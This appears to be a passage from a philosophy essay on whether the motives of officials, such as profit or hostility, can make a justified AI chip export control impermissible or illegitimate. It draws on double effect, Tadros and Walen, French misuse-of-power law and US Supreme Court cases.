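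Whether a control is permissible can depend on how likely American developers are to use the lead it gives them for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent without the control. With it, the chance falls to 6 per cent if the developers use the lead for safety work, but rises to 11 per cent if they race ahead and their rivals cut corners to catch up. If *p* is the probability that they use the lead for safety work, the control lowers the risk by an average of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, percentage points. If only a reduction of more than one point would justify the burdens on everyone else, the control is permissible only if *p* is above 0.4.

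If officials want the lead for the sake of safety, *p* might be 0.7, and the average reduction would be 2.5 points. If they want market share instead, *p* might be 0.2, and the average reduction would be zero. So the same rule could be permissible when one government imposes it and impermissible when another does.

Scanlon can accept this, because motive matters here only as evidence of *p*, and there are other ways to change *p*. A law that made developers spend the lead on safety work could raise *p* above 0.4 even under greedy officials. But sincere officials may leave office before their rule takes hold, as the officials who wrote the AI Diffusion Rule did.

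It would be odd for a government to forecast its own conduct as if it had no control over it. If it can make its developers slow down, it should decide to do so. McMahan makes the related point that what Alfred may do depends on his options, not on what he is willing to do. By the same reasoning, a government that refuses to slow its own developers can't defend the control as the best option it is willing to take. Allies and rivals can't control how Washington uses its lead, so they have to forecast it, and motive is some of the best evidence they have.

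### Does the pilot case prove enough?

Thomson's pilot case makes it seem absurd that intentions could matter. McMahan thinks this only seems absurd because someone trying to act permissibly usually has no settled intention to find by looking inward, since what she intends will depend on what she concludes she may do. But a bomber who already means to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and McMahan would tell him that he may not.

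Saemi adds that the pilot can ask, without looking inward, what larger action he is engaged in and whether it is an attack on a legitimate target. An official could likewise ask whether she is taking part in an effort to prevent attacks or an effort to win customers, and she might learn more from the minutes of the meetings than from introspection.

Even Markoč, who accepts Thomson's conclusion, thinks the argument from oddness fails. He rests his own case on the failure of attempts to show that a bad intention makes an act wrong. That is weaker support than the pilot case seems to offer, since someone could always come up with a better attempt. The pilot case shows what an official should normally think about when she decides, but it doesn't prove that her reasons could never count against what she does.

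### Choosing one's reasons

McMahan also argues that Alfred has a third option besides letting his wife die and giving her the medicine in order to kill her. He could give it to her with an acceptable intention, and that may be what he ought to do. Alfred's false belief that the medicine is poison complicates this, but McMahan thinks the complication is irrelevant. On this view, a government with a bad motive for a useful control should impose it for a better reason rather than drop it.

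Scanlon replies that permissibility applies only to what an agent can choose, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. In response, McMahan imagines a man who could save a stranger with trivial sacrifice but would gain nothing by it, and who doesn't see her need as a reason to act. If the man can't choose to see it as one, he can't choose to save her, and Scanlon would apparently have to say, implausibly, that he isn't required to.

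The appeal to choice is weaker still for governments. A government can order a department to base a licence rule on security evidence alone, exclude trade officials from the decision and have outsiders review the result. These steps change which considerations produce the rule, though they may not change what any official cares about.

McMahan, however, requires only that people not act for a wrongful reason, not that they act for the best one. Someone who refrains from theft just to stay out of prison does nothing wrong. By that standard, wanting one's own companies to win customers is probably acceptable too, so even McMahan could allow a justified control that officials adopted for that reason. A critic who relied on his view would have to identify a worse aim, such as keeping another country poor.

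### Lippert-Rasmussen's two pilots

Scanlon thinks that believers in double effect mistake a criticism of how the bomber decided for an explanation of why the bombing is wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges this diagnosis with two cases, discussed in Karol Wołk's *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2025). The Altruistic Terror Bomber kills civilians to end the war and so minimize total civilian deaths. She will profit from the raid but gives this no weight. The Selfish Tactical Bomber attacks a munitions factory and has no concern for the civilians who will die.

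The selfish pilot seems to decide in the worse way, yet the doctrine of double effect permits his raid, provided the military gain is large enough, and forbids the other pilot's. If believers in the doctrine were confusing the permissibility of an act with the quality of the agent's thinking, one would expect them to find his raid less permissible than hers. So they seem able to distinguish the two.

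Scanlon could answer that he meant a narrower confusion, that of treating the effect of civilian deaths on morale as a justification for a raid, and that only the altruistic pilot makes this mistake. Wołk instead replies that Scanlon's own theory of permissibility would survive even if his criticism of double effect failed. This seems right, since a test of what people could reasonably reject doesn't depend on a theory of why other philosophers go wrong.

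Lippert-Rasmussen's pair of cases also poses a problem for critics of the chip controls. Believers in double effect object to aiming at harm, so they can clear a selfish pilot and condemn an unselfish one. Someone who wants to condemn a useful control because greed motivated it will need a different doctrine.

### When the reason is part of the act

Lillehammer gives an example in which the intention is harder to separate from the act. A man tells a woman's friends, in front of her, that the judges of a talent competition threw her out in disgust. It is true, and it would have come out anyway, but he says it only to humiliate her. Lillehammer thinks the man's reason makes the act wrong, and that no deeper explanation is needed. He also suggests that, by Scanlon's own test, people might reasonably reject a principle that ignores what others intend when they treat them in otherwise permissible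 ways.

In his 2000 paper, Scanlon left this possibility open. He said it would take a more general argument to show that intentions never make an act wrong, and that one should ask what reasons people have to want principles that depend on intention.

Those reasons look weak when a control prevents a catastrophe. A company that can't buy chips bears the same cost whatever officials in Washington wanted. Frances Kamm similarly holds that the victims of a bomber with bad intentions have no right that he act only for good reasons. The company may understandably resent losing business for someone else's profit. But a principle that forbade justified controls whenever officials had bad motives would leave other people exposed to attacks that the controls could have prevented, and their objection to that principle is much stronger.

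Lillehammer's objection can have real force when less is at stake. If officials required Chinese engineers to attend pointless interviews just to humiliate them, the burdens alone would probably make the rule unjustifiable, but the engineers could reasonably say that the humiliation was the main thing wrong with it.

### Judging the act and judging the agent's doing of it

One can also question the premise that permissibility is about what an agent may do. Following Matthew Hanser, Saemi distinguishes whether a type of act is permissible from whether a particular person acted permissibly in doing it. Driving to the store is normally permissible, but someone who drives there in a neighbour's car without asking acts impermissibly. Saemi thinks Scanlon's argument works for types of act and leaves open whether intention matters to whether a particular person acted permissibly. If so, Washington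 might act impermissibly in imposing a control even though imposing it is a permissible type of act.

This affects the verdict on those officials, but it matters much less to a legislature deciding whether to keep the control or an ally deciding whether to join it. McMahan describes a commander who must choose a pilot for a justified raid on a military facility next to a children's hospital. One pilot would fly for the right reason but would probably be shot down or miss. The other would almost certainly succeed but would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the competent pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may send him anyway, because the mission's success matters more. An ally could similarly believe that American officials are acting wrongly and still help enforce their control, as long as it has checked for itself that the danger is real.

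## The case that intentions can make a justified policy wrong

Thomson and Scanlon would say that a government acts permissibly when it imposes a life-saving chip control, even if it does so only to win customers for its own companies. Their opponents think that an agent's aims, or the reasons it acts on, can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The oldest argument of this kind concerns intended harm, so a critic who uses it has to show that the officials who imposed the control meant to harm someone.

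### Is a rival's weakness intended?

According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that an agent intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm that the agent merely foresees. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas. Scanlon attacked a strict version, on which nothing could justify aiming at an innocent person's death. Wołk agrees with the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood that this version is absolutist. A weaker one suits export controls better, since hardly anyone thinks it is always wrong to slow a company down. Applied to a chip control, it gives this argument:

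1. Intended harm needs a stronger justification than foreseen harm of the same size.
2. The officials behind the control intend to weaken a rival, which harms people there.
3. The safety benefit is large enough to justify that harm as a side effect, but not as something intended.
4. So the control is wrong, although the same control would be permissible if officials merely foresaw the harm.

The third premise depends on how much extra weight intended harm carries. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros, whose book *The Ends of Harm* (2011) Alec Walen criticizes in *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (2013), multiplies the weight of a harm when it involves using a person as a mere means. Suppose a control prevents 10 units of expected harm and inflicts 4. If the multiplier is 2, the harm counts as 8 and the control is still permissible. If the multiplier is 3, the harm counts as 12 and the control is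 wrong. More generally, if a control prevents harm *B* and inflicts harm *H*, and the multiplier is *m*, intention changes the verdict only when *B* lies between *H* and *mH*. For a control that prevents a pandemic but slows down chatbots, *B* is far above that range.

The second premise is harder to assess, because weakening a rival can play different roles in an official's plan. Sometimes it is a side effect. If a control on chips for weapons laboratories also delays a hospital's diagnostic model, the delay doesn't help the plan succeed, and officials would be glad if the hospital found other chips. In that case, they only need to show that the harm is proportionate.

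In other cases the control works by weakening its target. It stops a weapons laboratory by leaving it less capable, but someone planning an attack has little claim to the tools for it. Amodei's argument for a lead is more troubling because it requires holding back civilian developers, who may have no hostile plans, to give American researchers time.

Even so, a distinction by Warren Quinn that Walen mentions may help Amodei. Quinn separated harm that removes someone who is in the way from harm that exploits the victim, and thought the second harder to justify. The test is whether the plan would go just as well if the victims had never existed. American researchers would have their extra time even if China had no AI industry, so the lead doesn't exploit Chinese developers. But if Washington ruined Chinese companies to extract a trade concession from Beijing, it would be exploiting them, because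 the plan couldn't work without them.

Officials can also want the rival's weakness as an end in itself. *Reconsidering Double Effect* (2016), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, describes two generals who order a bombing that has a lawful military rationale. General A orders it despite the civilian deaths he expects, while General B orders it because he wants those deaths, and waits for a military rationale only because he fears prosecution. Double effect counts most clearly against officials who resemble General B, such as one who wants to keep Chinese people poor and treats a real weapons danger as his opportunity to do so.

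Wanting customers is different, because a company that wins a sale intends its competitor to lose it, and few people think this needs a special justification. Winning the sale through a government prohibition is not ordinary competition, but we can ask whether the prohibition is fair without asking what officials intended.

Critics of double effect also dispute the first premise. Scanlon knew of no satisfying explanation of why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter morally. Steinhoff (2019) reviewed later attempts and concluded that the doctrine still had no reasonable rationale. Thomson's Loop case is also awkward for the doctrine. In the standard case, most people think a bystander may switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so they survive only if the trolley hits the one and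 stops. Switching still seems permissible to many people, although the plan now depends on hitting him.

Frances Kamm answers that the bystander in the Loop case acts because the one person will be hit, but not in order to hit him, just as the host in her example gives a party because her friends will help clean up, but not in order to get their help. In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao (2008) questions whether her principle fits Loop and whether it is valid. The principle would also give officials an easy defense, since they could say that they restricted chips because rivals would fall behind but never intended them to.

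In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, Howard Nye avoids this excuse by taking intentions out of the doctrine. He thinks a rule against acting with certain intentions shows an obsession with "the purity of our own hearts", and he prefers a rule against harmful means. Under his version, a control that makes people safer by holding back innocent developers needs the stronger justification whichever government imposes it and whatever its officials want. A critic who accepts this doesn't have to prove anything about motive, but also can't object to motive on these grounds.

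### Acting on the reason that justifies

Double effect applies only to harm, whereas Matthew Hanser's account applies to any bad reason. As Saemi quotes him, a person acts permissibly only if the action embodies a practical inference, a piece of reasoning from considerations to action, whose justifying force no moral consideration defeats. For the selfish officials, the argument runs as follows:

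1. Whether someone acted permissibly depends on whether the reasoning she acted on justified what she did.
2. A consideration that she disregarded was no part of that reasoning.
3. The officials disregarded the danger and acted for the sake of market share.
4. Market share doesn't justify the burdens of the control.
5. So the officials acted impermissibly, although a good reason was available.

This view fits some roles well. A judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin acts wrongly, even if the evidence supports the conviction. But a judge owes the defendant a reasoned decision, and Scanlon could explain the wrong as a breach of that duty rather than by a general truth about permissibility.

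Saemi objects that Hanser's account counts too many acts as impermissible. A man might stick pins in a doll because he believes this will kill his enemy. His reasoning is terrible, so Hanser's account implies that he acts impermissibly, although he has only damaged a doll. The account would make any harmless or helpful act impermissible if someone did it for a bad purpose.

One can also hold that permissibility depends on good reasoning but not on the reasoning the agent actually used. Hlobil, in *Explaining Deontic Status by Good Reasoning*, holds that an act is permissible if a good practical inference to it is available to the agent. Officials who have read the evidence about a danger have such an inference available, even if they ignore it. So the dispute is about the first premise, and a defender of Hanser has to explain why the reasoning officials actually used matters more to the people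 they restrict than the reasoning they could have used.

Tadros offers a different account, on which a permissible act is "an option for a person who is properly motivated". A properly motivated bystander could switch a trolley away from five people and toward one, but she could not topple a large man in front of it, because she would have to intend harm to him. Tadros thinks that a bystander who switches the trolley in order to kill the one person acts wrongly because of her intention. By the same reasoning, a conscientious government could impose a control that prevents attacks, but a government that imposes the same control out of malice acts wrongly.

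Walen objects that this makes the malicious bystander too much like a murderer. She wants only the death of the one, whereas the bystander who topples the large man at least wants to save the five. If intentions make these acts wrong, hers should be worse, yet it seems much less bad. Tadros could say that switching is a less serious kind of act, but then he would be relying on how the harm comes about rather than on what she intends. In Walen's view, the malicious bystander exploits a loophole. She deserves blame, but the death she causes is justifiable, and at most she wrongs her victim by insulting them. Officials who use a real danger as their excuse for a proportionate control seem to be in a similar position. A company that loses access to chips can resent the insult, but it had no right to keep that access.

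### The poisoned pipe

Tadros has a better argument, from cases where someone has a justifying reason but doesn't act on it. A boss offers a reward for killing a man. A and B, each aware of what the other is doing, put poison in separate pipes leading to the man's house. Either dose alone would kill him slowly and painfully, but together they kill him swiftly. Both poisoners want the money, and both seem to act wrongly, although each spares the man a worse death. Now suppose B can't stop A and adds his poison only to spare the man pain. Many people think B then acts permissibly. He does the same thing as in the first case, with the same result, so Tadros concludes that B's intention makes the difference.

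The greedy version of B resembles the selfish officials. He knows of something that might justify his act, and he ignores it.

Markoč, following Derek Parfit, tries to explain these cases without intentions by asking what B would have done if A had not acted. The greedy B would have poisoned the man anyway, while the kind B would have left him alone. On this counterfactual view, B acts impermissibly if and only if he would have acted even if A had not.

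As Markoč admits, the view fails in some cases. Suppose X is about to poison someone, and Y, who would never have thought of it himself, uses a more painful poison first to impress X. Y would not have acted without X, so the view wrongly clears him. In another case, if A did nothing, a third poisoner would kill the man even more cruelly, and the kind B would step in then too. B would have acted without A, so the view wrongly condemns him.

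Markoč therefore adds the condition that there must be sufficient reason for the act, and in the end those reasons explain whether it is permissible. The kind B may add his poison because the man will suffer less, but the greedy B has the same reason available. If A and B act at the same time, Markoč has to say that each greedy poisoner acts permissibly. He qualifies this by saying that they act impermissibly together, since as a pair they have no reason to kill the man. He concedes that the result goes against many people's intuitions. This is a serious drawback, and Tadros's view avoids it.

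This case proves less about chip controls than it seems to, because the poisoners together create the suffering that each one's dose relieves, whereas officials who restrict chips to win customers didn't create the danger of an engineered virus. The greedy poisoner may seem so clearly guilty because he took part in a murder, not because he ignored a good reason for what he did.

An AI race is more like another of Tadros's cases, in which three robbers have each threatened to kill the family of any gang member who backs out. Each robber then has a reason to go ahead, but Markoč points out that the gang as a whole has none, because its own members are making the threats. Two governments that each race because the other is racing are in much the same situation. Each may be justified in holding the other back, given what the other is doing, but neither could defend what they do together.

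Walen explains the poisoners in a third way. He thinks it is often permissible to act for an illicit reason but wrong to act on an illicit intention, which is a plan that would direct the agent to do something impermissible in circumstances he could foresee. The greedy poisoner has such a plan, because he would kill for the money even if the death spared no one pain. General B acts for an illicit reason, but he has no illicit intention if he will bomb only when bombing is permissible.

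This test is useful for judging officials who want customers. If they would restrict chips only when a real danger justified it, Walen would criticise just their attitude. If they would restrict chips whenever it was to their advantage, they have adopted a wrongful plan, even if the control they have imposed so far is justified.

Tadros objects that this test treats the greedy poisoner the same as a man who buys a coffee but would have shot the barista if she had refused to serve him. Each does something justified while being ready to do something that isn't, yet the poisoner is a murderer and the customer has committed no crime. Walen replies that the customer does act wrongly but is much less culpable, because he only wants a coffee and the barista is very unlikely to refuse, whereas the poisoner set out to kill for money. Officials who want customers may have an equally innocent aim, but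 they can expect many occasions when a restriction would win customers and no danger would justify it. Walen admits that his view has a drawback, since it implies that the greedy poisoner is guilty of something like attempted murder or attempted manslaughter, when most people would call him a murderer.

### A sound rule adopted out of hostility

Discrimination is the most familiar area in which a person's reason for acting seems to decide whether the act is wrong. Walen observes that even the toughest hate-crime laws only increase the sentence for something that was already a crime. Employment law goes further, because an employer's reason can make an otherwise lawful dismissal unlawful. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for no reason, but not because of her race.

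Such laws don't settle the philosophical question. Chiao (2013), in *Punishment and Permissibility in the Criminal Law*, notes that the US Supreme Court also relies on intention when it distinguishes a criminal punishment from a civil penalty by asking whether the legislature had a punitive intent. Chiao argues that this test depends on the highly controversial claim that intentions bear directly on what it is permissible to do.

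A critic of chip controls needs an example in which the policy is justified, and nothing justified dismissing the worker. Suppose that several people have died in fires in a town's crowded boarding houses. The fire chief recommends a limit on the number of occupants. The council adopts her text word for word, but most councillors vote for it because they want the immigrants who live there to leave.

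If acting out of hostility to a group is wrong in itself, the council acted wrongly. Scanlon could agree that the immigrants have a serious complaint about what the vote expressed, and good reason to fear how the council will enforce the limit. But without the limit they would still be living in houses that catch fire. Motive seems able to settle whether an act is wrong when the agent is free to act or not and nobody else much needs the act, as with the dismissal, but it matters less when people's lives depend on the rule.

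The November rule on rented computing resembles a discriminatory rule in that it sorts companies by where they or their parent companies have their headquarters, rather than by what they have done. A Chinese company that makes translation software and has never worked with the military faces the same threshold as one that has. Its employees could reasonably feel that the US government had judged them by their country.

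On the other hand, where a company is headquartered affects which government can compel it to hand over technology, which is relevant to security in a way that race is not. The test also doesn't depend on ancestry. It covers a German subsidiary of a Chinese parent but not an independent Texas company run by an engineer of Chinese descent. And hostility to a government is different from hostility to its people. An official can want the Chinese military to be weaker without thinking any less of Chinese citizens, though it would be hard to say that of an official who wanted those citizens to stay poor.

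So the headquarters test resembles discrimination mainly because it treats membership of a group as a sign of danger. Employers and police forces do this too, and people object because the sign is crude and the innocent have no way to clear themselves. A Chinese company could make the same objection to the November rule if it offered to accept inspections and the Bureau of Industry and Security refused to consider the offer. The objection would be just as strong if the officials bore China no ill will.

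### How far the two camps disagree

Matthew Liao (2012) defends a modest claim about intentions in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*. His "intention principle" holds that an agent's intention can sometimes make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, other things being equal. Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon have all described people who seem to act permissibly with bad intentions. Liao argues that confounding factors spoil these cases, and that we can see that intentions matter by looking at cases without such factors.

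Thomson's case of Alfred might be confounded. Alfred gives his wife medicine that he believes is poison, but she will die without it. Her need may be great enough to make giving it permissible even if his intention counts against it, so the case doesn't show that intentions are irrelevant. A fairer test would be a case where little depends on the act, such as Lillehammer's man who tells a true story only to humiliate someone. Many people think that man acts wrongly.

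But Liao's principle holds only "sometimes", so many acts could be permissible despite a bad intention, and a control that prevents a catastrophe while imposing modest burdens is a good candidate. Both camps would normally keep such a control, and both would reject one whose burdens were out of proportion to its benefits, however sincere the policymakers were. Even Tadros, who thinks the malicious bystander is liable to punishment, sees good reason not to punish her, because doing so would discourage other malicious bystanders from saving the five.

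The camps disagree about controls whose benefits only just outweigh their harms, the range between *H* and *mH*. With the numbers used above and a multiplier of 3, these are controls that prevent between 4 and 12 units of harm. The range would be narrow if anyone could measure the benefits well. But nobody has a precise estimate of how much the American chip controls reduce the risk of catastrophe, so a government with bad intentions can't be sure that its control is above the range.

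### Keeping the control for a better reason

Even if a bad motive makes a beneficial control wrong, a case Tadros discusses makes it hard to believe that the government should therefore lift the control. In the case, a malicious bystander is good at throwing trolley switches, while a well-meaning one is clumsy and might fail. It would be odd for the clumsy one to stop the skilled one just so that he could throw the same switch for a better reason. It would be similarly odd to lift a chip control until a better-motivated government could reimpose it, and buyers would stockpile chips in the meantime.

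Scanlon makes a similar argument against double effect. In his example, a woman is willing to save a man she hates, but only because his death now would give his heir money to spend on a political campaign against her. Scanlon thinks that defenders of double effect must tell her to let the man die if she can't save him for a better reason. Cavanaugh doubts this. He says that they normally use the doctrine to judge optional acts, whereas she has a duty to rescue the man. He adds that they address competent agents, who can do the right thing for the right reason.

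The distinction between optional and obligatory acts helps decide whether a control should be repealed. If people would die without the control, the government has a duty to keep it, whatever its past motives. If the control is merely optional, lifting it does less harm, and a critic who thinks that intentions matter can reasonably ask the government to lift it.

Usually it is better to keep the control for a better reason. Alexander Pruss argues that people can often choose which of their reasons to act on, much as they can choose to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. He imagines a doctor whose patient has a month to live and once did something terrible to her best friend. An experimental drug has a 90% chance of killing the patient at once and a 10% chance of extending his life to a year. She can recommend it in the same words either as revenge or because it is his best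 hope, and Pruss finds it very plausible that she can switch between these reasons.

A government can easily announce a new reason for a rule, so the announcement proves little. The government has to reconsider the rule on the safety evidence, with a real possibility of dropping or narrowing it. An honest review would probably keep some parts and drop others. It might, for example, open the Malaysian exemption to companies that aren't American.

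The original motive also would not taint everything that officials later do under the rule. Like Hanser, FitzPatrick (2003) distinguishes types of act from particular acts, and he uses the distinction to defend double effect in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*. Imposing a control and refusing a licence under it two years later are separate acts, so a conscientious official can permissibly enforce a rule that greedy predecessors wrote. A greedy official can also misuse a well-intentioned rule.

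If the government refuses to reconsider, its allies have to decide whether to encourage it to keep the control. Encouraging wrongdoing seems wrong, so if the government acts wrongly in keeping the control, its allies apparently shouldn't encourage it. Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, considers this problem as an objection to theories that focus on intention. He and Tadros both conclude that one may encourage someone to act impermissibly when trying to achieve something permissible through that act. An ally could therefore urge the US government to keep the part of a control that prevents attacks, while complaining that American companies were profiting from the rest.

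## Why the motives of officials may count for legitimacy

An ally could accept that a chip control is justified and still doubt that Washington has the right to impose it. That doubt is about legitimacy, and some of the reasons for ignoring motive when judging whether an act is permissible don't apply to legitimacy.

Scanlon's case for setting motive aside started from the person deciding what to do. Brinkmann (2017), in *Political Anti-Intentionalism*, points out that legitimacy has no exact parallel to this perspective, because citizens and observers use the concept to assess laws and rulers, especially when they disagree. A citizen can reasonably ask what her government is trying to achieve, even if it is odd for Thomson's pilot to examine his own intentions.

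Private individuals also act mostly with what belongs to them. Someone who owns a warehouse full of chips can usually refuse to sell them to a neighbour he dislikes. But an export official who refuses a licence is using a power that other people gave her for a purpose.

### A power given for one purpose and used for another

This suggests an argument from entrusted authority:

1. Officials have no power of their own to restrict trade. They have only what the public has given them through the law.
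2. The public gave them this power for certain purposes.
3. An official who uses it for some other purpose does something that nobody authorised her to do.
4. So she acts without authority, even if an official with the right purpose could have made the same decision.

Under French administrative law, officials commit *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power, when they use a power for a purpose other than the one for which the law gave it to them. The classic case is *Pariset* (1875). France had made match manufacture a state monopoly in 1872, and the state owed compensation to the private manufacturers it put out of business. Prefects, who represent the state in each department, already had the power to close dangerous or unhealthy works. In 1874 the prefect of Oise used that power to shut a match factory, on instructions from the finance ministry. The Conseil d'État, France's highest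 administrative court, annulled his order because he had used his safety powers for another purpose.

The Revue générale du droit's *Autorisations de police et détournement de pouvoir* (2014) describes a similar temptation for town councils. A council whose slaughterhouse was losing money could issue a regulation forcing butchers to use it, and the Conseil d'État annulled several such orders. The councils wanted the fees, although inspecting all the meat in one place may well be good for public health.

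Safety played no part in the match cases. The argument against the closure in the companion case, *Laumonnier-Carriol*, was that nobody had even alleged a safety interest. The French court has been more lenient when purposes are mixed. In 1971 it upheld a plan to reroute a road at Sochaux because the new route served ordinary traffic, even though it also plainly benefited the carmaker Peugeot. By that standard, a chip control that officials adopted both for safety and to help American industry would probably survive.

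What the public authorised also matters. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of the Bureau of Industry and Security's power over exports, limits export controls to what national security and foreign policy require. But it also declares that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. An official who restricts chip exports to preserve that lead is arguably doing what Congress asked, unlike one who restricts them to reward a campaign donor.

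Brinkmann objects that if legitimacy is a right to rule, bad intentions shouldn't normally destroy it, because people don't generally lose their rights by exercising them for bad reasons. For example, someone who owns a pen has the right to waste it, and a callous army commander keeps his right to command, though he would lose it by ordering war crimes.

The pen is a poor model for public office, since its owner holds it for his own benefit. The commander is a better model, and he does seem to keep his command. But if he orders his soldiers to guard a bridge only so that a friend's lorries can cross it, he misuses his authority in giving that order, even though guarding bridges is normal military work.

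Brinkmann could accept even this. He allows that people might set up a government on condition that it acts only for public reasons, in which case its intentions would matter because of that condition. He denies only that intentions matter fundamentally, apart from any such agreement. In his main example, a democracy elects religious fanatics, who introduce a fairer welfare system. They follow the proper procedures, listen to everyone and offer reasons that anyone could accept, but their aim is to bring about the Kingdom of God. Brinkmann thinks the reform is fully legitimate. It is hard to say whose trust the fanatics have betrayed, unless voters gave them power on condition that they not use it for religious ends.

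### What a foreigner can say

The argument from entrusted authority works best for Americans. Voters elected the Congress that gave the Bureau its powers, so an American chipmaker that loses sales to a pretextual control can complain that officials misused a power they held on the public's behalf. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia never entrusted the Bureau with anything, so he seems to have no complaint of this kind.

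He might instead conclude that Washington has no authority over him, however good its motives, if he never gave it any. Whether this is right depends on what the control does. When Washington forbids an American company to ship him chips, it claims a right to direct the company but not him, though he may think it unfair that he goes without. It does claim a right to direct him when it tells him which customers he may serve with chips he already has. He may have agreed to such conditions when he bought American chips, but the conditions can change after the sale, and he had few other places to buy.

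Authority can also come from an emergency. A hotel guest who can see where a fire is may start telling the others which stairs to use. Nobody appointed him, but the others probably ought to do as he says. Because his authority comes from the fire, it covers only getting people to safety, and he abuses it if he sends them past his brother's bar in the hope that they will stop for a drink. A government that restricts chips to prevent a catastrophe that could kill Malaysians as well as Americans is claiming similar authority. That authority is likewise limited to its purpose, even though nobody entrusted the government with it.

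The guests should take the stairs past the bar if those are the safest, as an anti-intentionalist would reply, but guests who could tell which stairs were safest wouldn't need his directions. They have to follow him without checking, so they depend on his motive. Foreigners are in a similar position when the Bureau relies on secret intelligence or decides applications case by case. If officials decide on commercial grounds, the Malaysian owner has no reason to defer to their judgment, even when they happen to be right.

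Brinkmann also argues that motives should be set aside because people need judgments of legitimacy to coordinate. Citizens disagree about which policies are good, so they need another way to tell which ones bind them. Elections and legal procedure work better for this than officials' motives, because motives are too hard to discern and a government can easily claim good ones. But this argument is about citizens of a single state. Malaysia and the United States share no elections and have no common procedure for export controls that could play the same role. A Malaysian who sets motives aside therefore has little left to judge the controls by except their effects.

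The difficulty of discerning motives also does not show that they are irrelevant. Brinkmann argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that ordinary people may be unable to find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate. He also makes an exception for a purpose that is clear and clearly vile, such as keeping a minority destitute. A control that openly aimed to keep another country poor might fall under that exception.

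### Three American cases on bad purpose

American judges have long disagreed about whether a bad purpose can invalidate a rule. The Heritage Foundation's *Bad Intentions* defends the older view that it cannot, which it traces to Chief Justice John Marshall. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Marshall declined to treat legislators' corruption as grounds for setting aside a sale of public land they had approved.

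The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). After courts ruled against segregation in the public facilities of Jackson, Mississippi, the city integrated its parks, golf courses and zoo, but closed four swimming pools and gave up its lease on a fifth. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. Black residents argued that the real reason was opposition to integration, and the Court acknowledged some evidence for this.

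The city still won, by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a court can hardly determine the "sole" or "dominant" motive of a group of legislators. He added that striking down a law for its supporters' motives is futile, because they could pass it again for different reasons. He also stressed that the city had closed the pools to everyone.

The point about futility is weaker than it looks, because a council that has to vote again with the safety evidence in front of it may not find the same majority. Palmer's broad statement about motive has also lost much of its force, because two decisions later in the 1970s undermined it (Eisenberg, 1986, *Palmer v. Thompson*).

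In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Court struck down local ordinances without dissent. Followers of Santeria, a religion that practises animal sacrifice, had announced plans for a house of worship in Hialeah, Florida. The city responded by banning ritual sacrifice, citing public health and cruelty to animals. But the ordinances still allowed almost every other way of killing animals, including kosher slaughter, so they fitted the aim of suppressing Santeria much better than the city's stated purposes.

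The justices disagreed about whether the council members' motives mattered. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited hostile remarks by council members, but only one colleague joined that part of his opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia thought their motives were irrelevant. In his view, a law that singles out a religion is invalid even if lawmakers had good intentions, and a failed attempt to single one out does not by itself make a law invalid. The Court therefore ruled against laws whose terms reveal a forbidden target, but it did not settle whether a well-designed rule can be invalid because of what lawmakers wanted.

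*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is much closer to an export control, because it involved both a national-security rationale and a burden on foreigners. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. As a candidate, he had called for a complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States. The plaintiffs said the security rationale was a pretext.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider his statements but said it would uphold the policy if one could reasonably see it as resting on a "justification independent of unconstitutional grounds". It found that justification in the government's concern that some countries supplied too little information for proper vetting. It also pointed to exemptions, waivers and regular reviews, and to the removal of three Muslim-majority countries from the list. The majority thought any other president could have issued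 the same order.

In her dissent in *Trump v. Hawaii*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the security claim "superficial" and the policy a product of animosity. The following year, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court did reject an official's stated reason as contrived, but that case was a domestic dispute about a census question.

Courts would probably defer to the government in a challenge to the chip controls, as the majority did in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Even in that case, the foreigners seeking entry had no constitutional right to it, and the suit went ahead because Americans wanted to be reunited with their relatives.

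But the majority's grounds for judges to hold back, such as their limited competence in security matters, are no reason to think that motive is irrelevant to legitimacy. Kennedy, who joined the majority, wrote separately that officials whose decisions escape judicial review are still bound by the Constitution, and that the lack of review makes it more important that they obey it. Just Security's *Contrary to Popular Belief, the Court Did Not Hold that the Travel Ban is Lawful* goes further, arguing that officials who kept enforcing the ban were violating their oaths. On that reading, a rule can survive in court even if its makers had no right to adopt it for the reasons they did.

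### Must officials believe what they say?

Many liberal philosophers think that people who exercise political power owe others reasons those others could accept, an idea usually called public reason. This could mean that officials must sincerely believe the reasons they give, or only that good reasons must exist. John Rawls seemed to require belief when he wrote that we exercise political power properly only if we "sincerely believe" that the reasons we would offer for our actions are sufficient. But Brinkmann finds that most writers on public reason, including Rawls, leave room for either reading.

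In *Judicial Sincerity*, the legal philosopher Schwartzman (2008) argues that judges must be sincere, meaning that they must believe the reasons they give. He distinguishes sincerity from candour, which also requires judges not to conceal other things that bear on the decision. He considers candour desirable but thinks sincere justification is enough for legitimate adjudication. A judge who believes the law supports her ruling could say so without mentioning that she also felt sorry for the plaintiff.

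His defence starts from the idea that officials owe a public justification to the people they bind. People can't test a decision if the official believes something other than what she tells them. Suppose the Bureau refuses a licence to a Malaysian company because its chips might end up in China. The company then fits trackers and invites inspectors. If the officials believed their own reason, they now have to reconsider. If they never thought diversion was a serious risk and wanted American companies to get the business, they will find some other objection, and the company has wasted its money.

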